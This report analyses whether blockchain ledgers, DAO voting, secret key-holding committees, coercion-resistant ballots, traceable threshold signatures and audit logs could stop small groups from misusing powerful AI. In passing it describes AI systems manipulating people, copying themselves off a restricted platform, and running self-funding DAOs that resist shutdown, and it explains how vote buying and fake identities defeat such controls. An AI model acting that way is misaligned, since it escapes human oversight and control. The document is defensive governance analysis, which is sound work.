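The main human adversary in the paper is the "Rogue Programmer", who takes the last step to a dangerous AI alone, using work that others have published. Carlson cites as a precedent a Chinese scientist who used freely available techniques to edit human genes, despite the scientific community's publicly stated concerns. The community had no way to enforce those concerns, and Carlson wants AI developers to have one. However, the signatories can withhold an algorithm only from people who don't already have it. The company that wrote the algorithm had a copy before putting anything on the ledger, and its leaders could keep that copy.

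Carlson is more worried about governments than about company leaders. He predicts that states will seize AI technology unless scientists and companies set up their own controls. He argues that a market of private licence holders is harder to corrupt than one central authority, but does not explain how a licence on a ledger would stop a state willing to seize the computers.

### Moral rules as code

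The measures on values depend on a program being able to apply a moral rule. Carlson defines an action as moral if it affects nobody else or if everyone involved agrees to it voluntarily. This definition is appealing because it is more precise than most alternatives, which require someone to decide what is good for other people. But a program would still have to determine whether an agreement was really voluntary.

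Carlson admits that the rule may not cover an AI that understands human psychology well enough to manipulate people, and that an AI could gain unlimited control over resources through voluntary trades. Police and military AI would need a modified rule because their work involves force. These are serious gaps for preventing a coup, since plotters would probably rely on persuasion, military robots, or both. The ledger can stop someone from secretly editing the rule about when a robot may use force, but people still have to write the rule and decide what it means.

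Storing values on a ledger also doesn't make an AI follow them. Carlson imagined an AI whose decisions followed from explicit principles, like theorems from postulates, and called this an ideal. Today's language models have no such list of principles inside them. Anthropic publishes a constitution and uses it in training. Allen and colleagues explain that this lets the AI itself give feedback based on the document. People could use a ledger to check that nobody had altered the constitution, but not that the training had worked.

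Carlson expects AI systems eventually to produce their successors within fractions of a second, too fast for people to intervene, and so proposes controlling the process with smart contracts. Each generation would have to license essential components from the one before, and a contract would unlock the next generation's technology only after perhaps 500 competing AIs agreed. As with the weekly signature for chips, the default is to stop, so a slow ledger would delay permission without letting anything dangerous through. But people would no longer have a vote, and if the 500 AIs shared a flaw or a hidden loyalty, requiring their agreement would be no safer than requiring one AI's.

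Carlson calls the eleven measures necessary and sufficient but offers no proof. Carlson also says that the measures alone do not seem to solve the problem of a single dominant AI, reports no working system, and calls for simulations.

Parts of the idea have since become technical standards. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard that gives AI agents registries for identity, reputation and validation. Only two of the 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents had reached final status. An agent that wants customers has a reason to register, but a group secretly running a model does not, so Carlson's identity codes would restrain such a group only if the hardware blocked unregistered software.

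### Could the AI itself be confined to a ledger?

A more radical idea is to run the entire AI on a blockchain, so that it can act only through transactions that everyone can see. A commenter on an internet forum objected that a safe AI slowed down by a blockchain would lose to a faster, unsafe one. This is still a good objection, since a blockchain can't run a large model at all.

The same commenter pointed out that the AI might use whatever power it had to copy itself to ordinary computers. A defender of the idea replied that the copy could do very little, because everything else would be on the blockchain, so it would be like a hyperintelligent computer without an internet connection. Another participant answered that such a computer could persuade someone to connect it, and that almost all ordinary computers are connected already. The defender then said the idea assumed a future in which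 the whole internet worked through blockchains. The reply was that a blockchain needs an ordinary network underneath it, because its computers have to send one another messages.

Copying is even easier in cases of small-group misuse, because the people who control the model can copy it themselves. But as the defender's reply suggests, even if copying can't be prevented, the systems a copy would need to act on can still require approval. Forethought, for example, recommends requiring approval from several officials for autonomous weapons. Such checks protect only the systems that have them, however, and a copied model could still give its owners advice, write software or persuade people.

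### Putting AI development under a DAO

Later proposals leave the model on ordinary computers and put only the decisions about it on the ledger. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, argue that the members of a DAO could decide which AI projects get money, what the terms of service are, and who can use the results. They give the example of 4,000 Google employees who petitioned in 2018 against the military use of their technology and persuaded the company to give up a contract. Management could still reverse that decision at any time because the employees had no voting power, which a DAO would have given them.

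The three worked for Algovera, which used blockchain votes to fund AI projects and paid for the paper with a grant. They still discuss the risks openly. Someone could buy control of the DAO, or pose as many different members. An AI could run a DAO without any people, use its earnings to buy computing power, and be hard to shut down. And if members had to vote on a discovery that might lead to AGI, they would all need to know about it, and any of them could leak it. This last problem is hard to solve, because withholding enough detail to prevent a useful leak may also leave members unable to judge what they are voting on.

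Allen and colleagues consider which decisions suit a vote. Members are poorly placed to choose the number of layers in a network and could not review all the text used in early training. They could contribute more to decisions about a model's values, the data for its later training, and the safety standards it should meet before release. AI companies have tried this on a small scale. Anthropic took part in the Collective Constitutional AI project, in which members of the public proposed principles and voted on them. A model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than one trained on a standard constitution. The Inclusive.AI project used voting methods from DAOs to consult underserved groups.

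These were consultations, and no major developer has let such votes bind it. Allen and colleagues see little commercial reason for a company to give up control, and think unclear legal liability may also deter companies. Even a binding vote on values would do little to stop an executive with access to a version of the model that ignores those values. To prevent misuse by small groups, the members would have to control who gets that version and who may retrain the model.

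### One decision from proposal to execution

Suppose a DAO has paid for a model, and a company asks it for $20 million and the key to an unrestricted version. DAOs already make payments of this size. In July 2021 the members of Uniswap, a currency exchange that runs on smart contracts, approved $20 million for a new lobbying group, according to Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*. A similar process for the model could work like this:

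1. The company publishes its request and holds informal polls away from the ledger. Uniswap requires two of these, and a proposal needs enough yes-votes in both to go further.
2. The company submits the proposal to a "governor" contract, the program that, as *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) explains, manages proposals, voting and execution. The submission includes the exact instructions to carry out, such as a payment to a particular account.
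3. Members vote for a fixed period. The contract adds up their votes and checks that there is a majority and that enough votes were cast.
4. If the proposal passes, the contract waits for a fixed time, perhaps two days. Members can use the delay to look for a hidden trick in the instructions. Many DAOs also have a security council, a small group that can overturn a vote if it suspects fraud.
5. After the wait, the contract carries out the instructions.

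The contract can make the payment without further human help, because the money exists as ledger entries that the contract controls. The key would need to be kept elsewhere, because blockchains do not normally keep data confidential and anyone could read a key stored in an ordinary contract. Several people could hold shares of the key and give them to the company once the approval appeared on the ledger, or trusted hardware could hold the key and check the ledger itself.

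A vote on the ledger therefore adds a condition for releasing the key, but the release still depends on the key holders. They can hand over the key without a vote if enough of them collude, and a successful vote has no effect if too many of them refuse. Many DAOs also rely on a few people to control their money, which they keep in a shared account run by a small number of trusted signers.

### Where the contract's control ends

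Once the company has the key and decrypts the model, the contract can't take either back. It can stop future payments and refuse future permissions, but it can't detect whether someone has copied the weights to another data centre or stop the copy from running.

A contract can also act only on what someone reports to it. The DAO might decide to cut off a developer who uses the model to plan a coup, but the contract would need an oracle to report the misuse. As Allen and colleagues explain, an oracle can prove that a report came from a particular source but not that the report is true. If the source is the developer's own monitoring system, the people suspected of misuse control the evidence. Reports from several independent inspectors would be better, and the contract could act when most of them agreed. But the inspectors would need access to the developer's computers, which only the developer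 or a government could grant.

Allen and colleagues suggest enforcing votes through deposits. A developer would lock up money in a contract and lose it unless it proved that it had trained the model as the members decided. Methods for proving this are still far from practical for the most advanced models, and the survey calls blockchain-enforced governance of AI "technically premature". A deposit can deter a company that wants to make money, because it can be larger than the profit from cheating. But even with better proofs, people who expect to take control of a country would probably forfeit the deposit.

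### Who holds the votes in existing DAOs

A smart contract's control is strongest over a DAO's own money and software, but a small group may still control the votes. In their 2025 editorial *Counterweights and Complementarities*, Li, Jin and colleagues favour blockchain as a counterweight to large AI companies, but they accept that using it does not guarantee decentralisation.

Fritsch and colleagues studied three DAOs in March 2022. In each, members have one vote per token and must assign their votes to a delegate, who can be themselves. Eight delegates together had more than half of the voting power at Compound, a lending service, compared with eleven at Uniswap and eighteen at ENS, a naming service. *The hidden danger of re-centralization in blockchain platforms* (Halaburda, 2025) also reports that eight addresses control about half of Compound's voting power. One person can have several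 addresses, or accounts, so the number of people may be even smaller.

Turnout was also low. On average, votes at Compound and Uniswap involved less than 10% of all tokens, compared with about 70% of shares at US company meetings. Many tokens were not yet in circulation, but 7.5% of the circulating tokens would have been enough to win an average vote. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* found that the largest voter in each Uniswap decision between September 2020 and April 2022 cast 46% of the votes on average. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (2023) found that 50 of the 4,186 accounts with voting rights at Compound had 99.23% of the delegated tokens.

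Large delegates seldom used this power against everyone else. They disagreed with the small delegates on only six of 84 proposals at Compound and on one proposal at Uniswap. This is mildly reassuring, but DAOs mostly vote on software changes and spending, so we can infer little from these votes about how the same delegates would behave if a vote could give them control of a powerful AI.

Newer data covers more organisations and looks no better. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries, using data from September 2025. In 39 of them, the top ten holders had more than half of the voting power. Thirty-six of the 48 require members to register before voting, and in those DAOs owners had registered an average of only 21% of the eligible tokens.

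Turnout is low partly because of apathy, but also because many people keep their tokens on an exchange or lend them out, and usually can't vote with them. An exchange could vote with its customers' tokens instead, which would concentrate power further. In 2022 Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap, then withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake.

Insiders also have an advantage. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs in which the project's own contributors had, on average, enough votes to decide alone in 7.54% of cases. They needed allies in the rest, but they also tend to write the proposals, and *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) finds that votes are associated with the choice of the proposal's author and with the order of the options. In 19 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues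 examined, there is no limit on the number of tokens, so a group that won one vote might be able to issue itself enough tokens to win the rest.

### Buying control

Outsiders can also buy a majority of the votes. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs. In ten of them, the attackers bought tokens that let them vote immediately, then used the votes to steal the treasury. Some DAOs prevent this by making voters lock up their tokens, sometimes for as long as four years. An attacker who ruins such a DAO can't sell the tokens before they lose their value. None of the DAOs in the study that use locking had suffered such an attack.

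Locking was meant to deter hostile buyers, but it has also concentrated votes. Many owners wanted the income from locked tokens without the long wait, so they gave their tokens to intermediaries, who lock them and keep the votes. One intermediary, Convex, now has 53% of the votes at Curve, a currency exchange, and another, Aura, has 65% at Balancer, a similar service. Locking might also work less well for an AI project, because it deters only people who care about the value of their tokens. A group that wanted the model could accept losing that value to get it.

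If a takeover succeeds, the other members may be able to leave. After the investor Justin Sun used his large holdings to take control of Steem, a social network on a blockchain, his opponents set up a separate network called Hive. They could do this because a public blockchain can be copied. Members of an AI project could do the same only if they could copy the model, and the project would have split up the weights or the key to prevent copying.

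### Votes by token, by person and by seat

A DAO doesn't have to give one vote to each token. The alternatives reduce the influence of money, but they require someone to check who the voters are.

| Voting rule | What it assumes about wealth | What it assumes about identity | How a small group could take control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vote per token | Nobody dangerous can afford a majority | Nothing | Buy or borrow tokens |
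| Votes in proportion to the square root of tokens | Some influence for the rich is acceptable | Each person has only one account | Spread tokens over many accounts |
| One vote per person | Wealth should not count | Someone can register every person exactly once | Control the register or create false people |
| One vote per seat | Depends on who fills the seats | The members are known and independent | Choose, bribe or threaten a majority of members |

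The square-root rule, called quadratic voting, shows why voters' identities matter. A member with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes, while one with 100 tokens gets 10, so a hundredfold difference in tokens becomes a tenfold difference in votes. But if the richer member splits the tokens equally among 100 accounts, each account gets 10 votes, or 1,000 in total. With 10,000 accounts, the total is 10,000 votes, the same as under the ordinary rule of one vote per token. Opening an account costs almost nothing, and Halaburda notes that the method works only if each person has just one.

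Another variation, conviction voting, gives members more votes the longer they have held their tokens. This makes a sudden purchase less useful. Allen and colleagues point out that it also prevents quick changes of direction, which would be a serious drawback in an emergency.

Checking identities makes one vote per person possible, but it can discourage people from taking part. Only two of the 48 DAOs studied by Pahari and colleagues require voters to prove who they are. One, the lending service Goldfinch, lets anyone own tokens but verifies people before they vote, and just 0.43% of its tokens are registered. The other, Nexus Mutual, verifies people before they can own tokens, and 72% of its tokens are registered. The timing of the check may therefore matter as much as the inconvenience.

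Whoever runs the register also gains power, because they can leave out opponents or add people who don't exist. World, a blockchain-based identity system, could help distinguish people from AI systems, but Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded it. A register meant to limit AI companies would need managers independent of them.

Giving votes to the members of a small council avoids the need to verify millions of people. Two of the DAOs studied, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, elect seven-member councils for six-month terms, with one vote per member. If a simple majority decides, a plotter needs only four members, so the safeguard depends on how independent the members are. Token holders elect them, which gives the rich back some of their influence. Public institutions could appoint the members instead, as in Buterin's scheme with three international bodies, but those institutions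 would then have to be trustworthy.

For the most sensitive decisions about AI, a council has two advantages over a general vote: it can meet within hours, and fewer people need to learn dangerous details. A wider group could still elect and remove its members, but removal has to work even if the council resists. Illuvium and ParagonsDAO hold elections off the ledger, and the outgoing members have to hand over the shared account themselves. Other DAOs, including Arbitrum and Synthetix, hold elections on the ledger, and a smart contract transfers the powers automatically. If council members also held shares of a model's key, the contract could transfer their powers to their successors, but the old members would still know their shares. The new council would need a new key, and someone would have to make sure that the old key no longer opened any copy of the model.

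## Should the people who hold the keys or votes be anonymous?

To take over a seven-member council, a plotter has to win over four members. The plotter knows whom to bribe, threaten or arrest if the members' names are public, but has to find four members among perhaps thousands of people if the names are secret.

Secrecy can also protect members from milder pressure. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) cites interviews indicating that DAO participants tended to vote with influential members to protect their reputations, because individual votes are usually public.

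The public can't judge whether anonymous key holders are independent. Five of them might work for the same company, or one person might hold five keys. Journalists might notice three named council members meeting a chief executive in private, but they can't watch people they can't identify. If anonymous members approve something terrible, nobody knows whom to question or remove. Anonymity also makes plotters harder to identify if they do collect enough key shares.

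Cryptographers have designed several compromises. Some hide members only until they have acted, others hide how members voted, and others let only an investigator learn who signed. The papers that introduced these tools concern blockchains, elections and finance, so using them to control AI is an extrapolation. Xia and colleagues do mention related research that combines zero-knowledge proofs with proof of personhood (proof that an account belongs to a distinct human) for AI alignment.

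### Committees that change before anyone can find them

*Can a Public Blockchain Keep a Secret?* (Benhamouda, Gentry and colleagues) proposes a way for a large network to store a secret, such as a signing or decryption key, and release it only under agreed conditions. Giving everyone a share of the secret would require too much communication, but an attacker could break into every computer on a small fixed committee. The paper proposes giving the shares to a small committee whose members are kept secret and replaced often.

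Participants become members through a lottery that each of them runs privately. Each participant applies a mathematical function to a public random number and their own private key. The result looks random, and nobody else can compute it, but the participant can later prove it is correct. If the target is 1,000 members from a pool of 100,000, each participant has a 1% chance of winning, and only they know whether they won.

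The winners can't simply become the new key holders. The old holders have to send them shares, and a winner who published an address for receiving them would no longer be anonymous. The lottery therefore chooses nominators, who choose the holders:

1. Each nominator secretly picks a random participant and creates a one-time pair of keys for that person.
2. The nominator publishes the public key, along with the private key encrypted so that only the chosen person can read it. The encryption also hides who that person is. The nominator then deletes the private key.
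3. All participants try to decrypt the published messages. Anyone who succeeds has a seat on the new committee.
4. Each old holder splits their share into new pieces, encrypts one for each seat, and deletes the original share. The holder then publishes the encrypted pieces with a zero-knowledge proof that the split was correct.
5. Each new holder combines the pieces for their seat into a share of the original secret.

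The last step works because, as in multi-party computation, holders can add shares and multiply them by known numbers. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, which uses arithmetic modulo 17, the secret was 7, and holders 1 and 3 had shares of 12 and 5. Multiplying the first share by 10 and the second by 8 and adding the results gives 160, which is 7 modulo 17. To hand over, holder 1 splits 12 with a new random line, 12 + 3x, into the pieces 15, 1 and 4. Holder 3 splits 5 with the line 5 + 6x into 11, 0 and 6. Each new holder multiplies the piece from holder 1 by 10 and the piece from holder 3 by 8, then adds the results, so the new shares are 0, 10 and 3. These lie on the line 7 + 10x, which still has the secret at x = 0, although nobody reconstructed it. As with any replacement of shares, a thief can't combine an old share with a new one.

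Publishing the pieces reveals the old holders to anyone watching the network, but by then they hold nothing an attacker could steal. Using the secret also reveals a committee's members, so the committee has to hand over new shares after every use.

*YOSO*, by Gentry, Halevi and colleagues, extends this approach from storing secrets to computing with them. The title stands for "you only speak once", because each participant sends one message and then has no further role. A new committee carries out each step, and more than half of every committee must be honest. A series of such committees could, for example, sign permissions for AI chips.

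Gentry and colleagues describe one of their protocols as practically efficient, but *SCALES*, which proposes a modified design, says this kind of computation requires too many resources to be practical. Choosing the committees also remains difficult. *Nested YOSO MPC* (Abraham, Chouatt and colleagues, 2025) says that existing methods have significant limitations, including how much data participants must broadcast. Running a large AI model this way is therefore even less realistic than with ordinary multi-party computation, though guarding a key is a much smaller task.

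### How the size of a committee affects its safety

An attacker can gain a seat in two ways. A corrupt nominator can choose an accomplice, or an honest nominator can choose a corrupt participant by accident. If a fraction *f* of the pool is corrupt, the nominator and the nominee are both honest with probability (1 − *f*)². For most seats to be held by honest participants, this must exceed one half, so *f* must be below 1 − √0.5, or about 29%. Benhamouda and colleagues also mention a variant that tolerates about 38%, but only against a weaker attacker.

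Below the limit, larger committees are safer. Suppose 20% of the pool is corrupt. If the lottery chose holders directly, each seat would have a 20% chance of being corrupt. With nominators, the chance is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. The table gives the resulting probability that more than half of a committee is corrupt.

| Committee size | Holders drawn directly | Holders chosen by nominators |
| --- | --- | --- |
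| 5 | 5.8% | 25% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 7.4% |
| 101 | 1 in 120 billion | 0.2% |
| 501 | Less than 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> | 1 in 13 billion |

Frequently replacing the committee gives the attacker more attempts to capture one. If a new 101-member committee is chosen every week and each has a 0.2% chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured within a year is about 10%. One is enough, because a captured committee can reconstruct the secret and keep it.

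Benhamouda and colleagues set much stricter requirements. They assume an attacker can influence the public random number and redraw the lottery up to 2<sup>64</sup> times, and they require the chance of a leak to be below about 1 in 10<sup>38</sup>. They calculate an expected committee size of 889 if 5% of the pool is corrupt, 1,556 at 10%, 7,759 at 20% and 38,557 at 25%, and find that no size is enough at 30%.

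These numbers suit a blockchain with a huge number of participants, but not a group of trusted AI experts. The 1,273 AI workers whom Carlson considered as signatories would be too few to fill even the committee for 10% corruption. A smaller committee with a less demanding safety target might be acceptable, but anonymity would give very little protection to a seven-member council drawn from only twenty candidates.

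In a blockchain where influence depends on tokens, participants who hold more tokens get more seats. The 29% limit then applies to tokens, so one participant with enough tokens could exceed it alone.

### Members who want to be found

The calculations assume that an attacker can't tell who is on the committee. But the members themselves know, so an attacker could publicly offer a million dollars to anyone who has a seat. A member could prove their membership by using their one-time private key, then sell their share. The attacker would then need to bribe only about half of the current committee instead of corrupting 29% of the pool.

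Secret committees protect better against hackers than against bribery, because a member who wants a bribe can contact the briber and offer to help. Gentry and colleagues were mainly concerned with attackers who disable or break into computers. To prevent bribery, members must be unable to prove to a briber that they did what the briber paid for.

### Why a secret ballot may not be enough

Elections have the same problem. In a typical online election, each voter posts an encrypted ballot on a public board, and several servers shuffle the ballots before decrypting them. Nobody can link a decrypted vote to a voter, but someone who wants to control a vote can give the voter a ballot they have already encrypted and check that it appears on the board. They could also demand the voter's private key.

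*Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2013) describes a protocol, first published in 2005, that is meant to prevent voters from being coerced. Earlier researchers had aimed for "receipt-freeness", which means that voters can't prove how they voted even if they want to, so a voter can take a bribe and vote differently. But a coercer can still make someone submit a randomly generated ballot, which will probably waste the vote. They can also order people to abstain and punish anyone on the list of those who voted, or take a voter's private key and vote in their place.

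The protocol defends against all three by letting voters deceive the coercer. Each voter receives a secret credential when registering and includes an encrypted copy with the ballot. A voter under threat can hand over a made-up credential and vote later with the real one. The election authorities compare the encrypted credentials with an encrypted list of valid ones, without learning which voter each belongs to, and discard ballots with false credentials. The coercer can see how many ballots the authorities discarded, but not whose they were. Honest participants can add a few ballots with false credentials so that the coercer can't tell from the count that a voter lied.

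This requires several things to go right:

- Voters must receive their credentials without the coercer watching or interfering, perhaps by post.
- They need an anonymous way to submit ballots, because a coercer who can see that someone voted can punish them for not abstaining.
- Most of the authorities must be honest.

The work of counting also grows with the square of the number of voters, so ten times as many voters means a hundred times as much work. Juels and colleagues consider the scheme practical only for small elections. A council overseeing an AI model would be small enough, but in a small group the result itself can reveal votes. If all seven members vote yes, everyone knows how each of them voted.

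The same trick is harder to use with shares of a key. In Benhamouda and colleagues' design, holders prove that their shares are valid, so that one dishonest holder can't stop the others from reconstructing the secret. A briber could demand the same proof before paying. Coercion resistance therefore works better for a vote on whether to release a key than for custody of the key.

### Programs that buy votes

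Buying DAO votes is already a business. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) estimates the vote-buying market at Curve to be worth more than $250 million, and reports that the service LobbyFi controls 8–14% of the votes on major proposals at Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. Smart contracts can automate these purchases, as *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) explains using the example of the marketplace Votium. The buyer doesn't have to trust each seller, because the contract can check the vote before it pays.

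Bribing voters may be cheap. Austgen and colleagues use a simple model in which a member gains a certain amount from one result and loses the same amount from the other, so a bribe has to be slightly more than twice that amount to change the vote. If 10,000 members each stood to gain or lose $50, bribing all of them would cost just over $1 million, which is very little compared with the value of a powerful AI model. But this calculation includes only money, and people who feared a coup might refuse a much larger bribe.

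*SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, concludes that bribing delegates could cost significantly less than bribing token owners. Delegates often vote with tokens that belong to other people, so they lose little if an attack makes the tokens worthless.

Members can see an open market for votes and respond to it, but a "Dark DAO" would hide both the purchases and the sellers. Austgen and colleagues built what they describe as the first working version, a prototype that can buy votes in DAOs on Ethereum. It uses trusted hardware to keep participation confidential and to pay sellers only if they vote as directed. They also built a version that is easier to use but hides less.

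A buyer with trusted hardware could defeat the false credentials in the protocol by Juels and colleagues. If a voter registers through that hardware, it can generate the credential and never show it to the voter. The voter then has no real credential to use later, so the buyer knows that the sale is genuine. To prevent this, the registrar would need to make sure each voter has direct access to their own credential.

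Austgen and colleagues don't consider Dark DAOs a current threat, partly because a few large holders decide most DAO votes. An attacker who needs only a few people can approach them individually. Spreading votes among thousands of small holders removes that option, but makes automated bribery more useful. Austgen and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that in their model a successful bribery campaign has to involve more of the tokens as a DAO becomes more decentralised.

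The most obvious defence against vote buying is to keep ballots secret. Snapshot, a widely used voting service, can encrypt votes while a poll is open, but it reveals them afterwards, so a buyer can still check how someone voted. Its developers have proposed keeping votes secret permanently.

Even then, the totals can reveal individual votes when voters have different numbers of tokens. In an example from Breckenridge and colleagues, Alice has 1.2 votes and everyone else has exactly one. If the result is 1,507 in favour and 2,510.2 against, Alice must have voted against. A large holder's vote can be equally easy to work out, because someone with 60 votes can't have supported an option that received only 40. An observer can then subtract that person's votes from the total and often work out the next largest holder's vote in the same way.

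Real token balances can have 18 decimal places, so usually only one combination of voters adds up to the published total. Ordinary computers can in practice find that combination for up to about 45 voters. Breckenridge and colleagues tested their methods on 3,844 DAO proposals whose individual votes were already public, and found that the totals alone would have exposed a significant fraction of the votes.

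Publishing only the winner would solve the problem but hide the turnout and the margin of victory, which members need in order to trust the result. The researchers instead suggest adding a small random error to the published totals and correcting the announced winner if the error changes it. This made bribery about four times as expensive on average in votes where at least five voters would have had to switch sides to change the result. It helped much less when a few large holders dominated. The analysis covers only yes-or-no votes.

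Giving every voter one vote would remove most of this leak, since each voter would add the same amount to the total. But that works only if nobody can vote twice.

### Proving that anonymous voters are different people

Someone who poses as many people can defeat both equal votes and secret committees. If 1,000 honest people join a pool and an attacker registers 415 false identities, the attacker controls more than 29% of the pool. Named members can be investigated, but an anonymous system has to exclude duplicates without identifying anyone.

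One way to keep voters anonymous while stopping anyone from voting twice is to separate registration from voting. A registrar checks that each applicant is a real person who has not registered before, then adds a hash of the applicant's secret number to a public list. To vote, the person gives a zero-knowledge proof that they know a secret number behind one of the hashes, without revealing which one, and publishes a code computed from the secret number and the name of the vote. Voting twice would produce the same code, so the system can reject the second vote. The code changes with each election, so nobody can link a person's votes across elections.

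The cryptography in this arrangement is easier than the registration. The registrar needs evidence that applicants are distinct people, and every common kind of evidence has weaknesses.

| Evidence | Why it limits people to one registration | How a small group could get around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government documents | The state gives each person one official identity | A government can issue documents to people who don't exist |
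| Iris or face scans | The system rejects a person it has scanned before | The scanner's operator can submit invented scans |
| Vouching | Members confirm that they know the applicant | A few accomplices can vouch for many false identities |
| Meetings held at the same time | Nobody can attend two at once | Organisers can report people who weren't there |

All four also show only who registered. A real person can pass the check and then sell or rent the credential, so someone who buys a thousand credentials can cast a thousand votes, each registered to a different person. Austgen and colleagues define Dark DAOs broadly enough to include attacks on such identity systems.

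The code that prevents double voting can also help someone buy votes, because voters who reveal their secret number can prove which code is theirs and therefore how they voted. A system that needs both anonymity and resistance to bribery must also hide this link, as Juels and colleagues' protocol does by comparing credentials in encrypted form.

### Signatures that only an investigator can trace

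Anonymous voting makes abuse hard to investigate. As a compromise, the small groups that would sign permissions for an AI model could publicly name all possible signers without revealing which of them signed.

Ordinary threshold signatures either reveal every signer to the public or hide the signers from everyone, including investigators. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo) describes a bank where three of five executives must approve a transfer. If the transfer is fraudulent, the bank needs to know which three approved it, but it may not want the public to know who approved every transfer.

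In outline, the method works as follows. The signers produce a signature that identifies them, encrypt it, and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted data contains a valid signature from enough people. Anyone can check the proof, but only someone with a separate tracing key can decrypt the signature and see the names. The signers can't frame someone who didn't sign.

The method also needs a "combiner", who collects the individual signatures and therefore learns who signed. A dishonest combiner could expose the signers but could not forge a signature. Boneh and Komlo built two reasonably efficient versions. They expect most groups to have fewer than twenty possible signers, which is about the size of the councils and international bodies in AI proposals.

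The tracing key is dangerous if misused. In a 3-of-5 scheme, naming the three signers also identifies the two members who did not sign. A government that wanted unrestricted access to a model could use the key to find the members who were resisting it. If too few members sign, there is no signature to trace, but the combiner still knows who took part.

Therefore, neither the developer nor any single government should hold the tracing key. If the signers held it, they could block an investigation of themselves. Destroying it would make abuse untraceable, and publishing it would end the signers' anonymity.

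Boneh and Komlo note that several parties could hold shares of the tracing key. Later designs restrict its use further. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2024) criticises Boneh and Komlo's scheme for relying on an honest combiner and an honest tracer, and proposes a decentralised version. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* (2024) requires a set number of witnesses to endorse each tracing.

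For an AI model, the tracers could be courts or public auditors in several countries, none of whom are also signers. Their names could be public, because capturing them would not give a plotter permission to run the model. The rules could also require them to record every tracing on a public ledger, so that a secret search for dissenters would break the rules even if enough tracers agreed to it. This requirement would not stop tracers from pooling their key shares and decrypting a signature privately, unless trusted hardware held the key and worked only after the tracing was entered on the ledger.

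With this arrangement, the public could judge whether the possible signers were independent, and a briber would find it harder to check what any one of them had done. That seems better for a small council than hiding its members. It would not protect them from a government willing to arrest all of them, so they would still need to live in different countries. It also could not stop signers from giving a buyer copies of their own signatures before the combiner encrypted them, because Boneh and Komlo designed the scheme to hide who signed from the public, not to stop signers from proving what they had done.

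## Can outsiders check what the holders of a model do with it?

A traceable signature lets investigators find out who approved a use of a model. They also need to know what happened next, and most of that evidence is on the developer's own computers. Several methods could let outsiders check the developer's account of what happened, though none of them blocks misuse.

Suppose an AI company tells a regulator that it used its most capable model only for approved work last year. The statement combines four claims:

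- Nobody has altered the company's record of uses.
- The approved model, and not some other one, produced the recorded answers.
- The record includes every use.
- Every use was legitimate.

Cryptography can provide strong evidence that a record is unaltered and that a particular model ran. It provides much weaker evidence that the record is complete, and almost none that the uses were legitimate.

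### A log with outside witnesses

The company can keep its record in a Merkle tree, the tree of hashes described earlier, and publish the single hash at the top, called the root. To prove that entry 3 of eight is in the log, the company shows an outsider the entry and three hashes:

1. The outsider hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4.
2. The outsider combines that with the hash covering entries 1 and 2.
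3. The outsider combines that with the hash covering entries 5 to 8, which should give the published root.

If the company had changed one word of entry 3, the last result would not match. The other seven entries stay private if the company adds a random number to each before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess a short entry, hash the guess and compare the two hashes.

If the company later adds entries 9 to 16, the new root combines the old root with one hash covering the new entries. Anyone who kept the old root can therefore use that hash to check that the first eight entries are unchanged.

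The company could still keep two logs that each pass these checks, and show the regulator the one without the chief executive's requests. Independent witnesses make this harder by signing each new root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed, so an honest witness never signs two conflicting roots. If outsiders accept only roots signed by four of five witnesses, two conflicting roots need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses must have signed both. The witnesses see only hashes, so they don't learn what anyone asked the model.

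Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose fraudulent website certificates. These logs work partly because website owners can search them for certificates they never requested. With an AI log, nobody is in an equivalent position to report a missing entry when a small group misuses the system, because the user who would know about it is part of the group.

### Attestation and published software

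Trusted hardware can attest to which model ran. When a server starts, it hashes the software and weights it loads, and a trusted chip in the server signs the hashes. An outsider can compare the signed hashes with a list of approved versions. The approved software could also write a log entry before each answer, so nobody could use that server without leaving a record.

This takes little extra computation but still depends on the chip's manufacturer and on whoever guards the building. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that current versions are typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale, because those models' weights take up several terabytes of memory.

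A hash is also of little use to outsiders who don't know what the software behind it does. Apple has deployed a system that tries to solve this, Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple says it lists the hash of every software version on these servers in a public log, and that customers' devices send data only to servers that attest to running a listed version.

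In October 2024 Apple gave outside researchers tools to inspect the system. They could check the log for consistency, download each release, run it in a virtual machine on a Mac, and test it with a demonstration model. Apple published the source code of some security components and offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Researchers had to analyse the rest of the software as compiled programs, and the tools did not let them examine the chips in Apple's data centres.

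Apple's design protects customers because their devices won't send requests to an unlisted server. A chief executive who wanted to use an unlisted server could get around this by using a device without that restriction.

### Proofs that a model produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip's manufacturer. The company publishes a fingerprint of the weights. After answering a request, it also publishes a fingerprint of the intermediate results, then shows that they pass a series of random checks.

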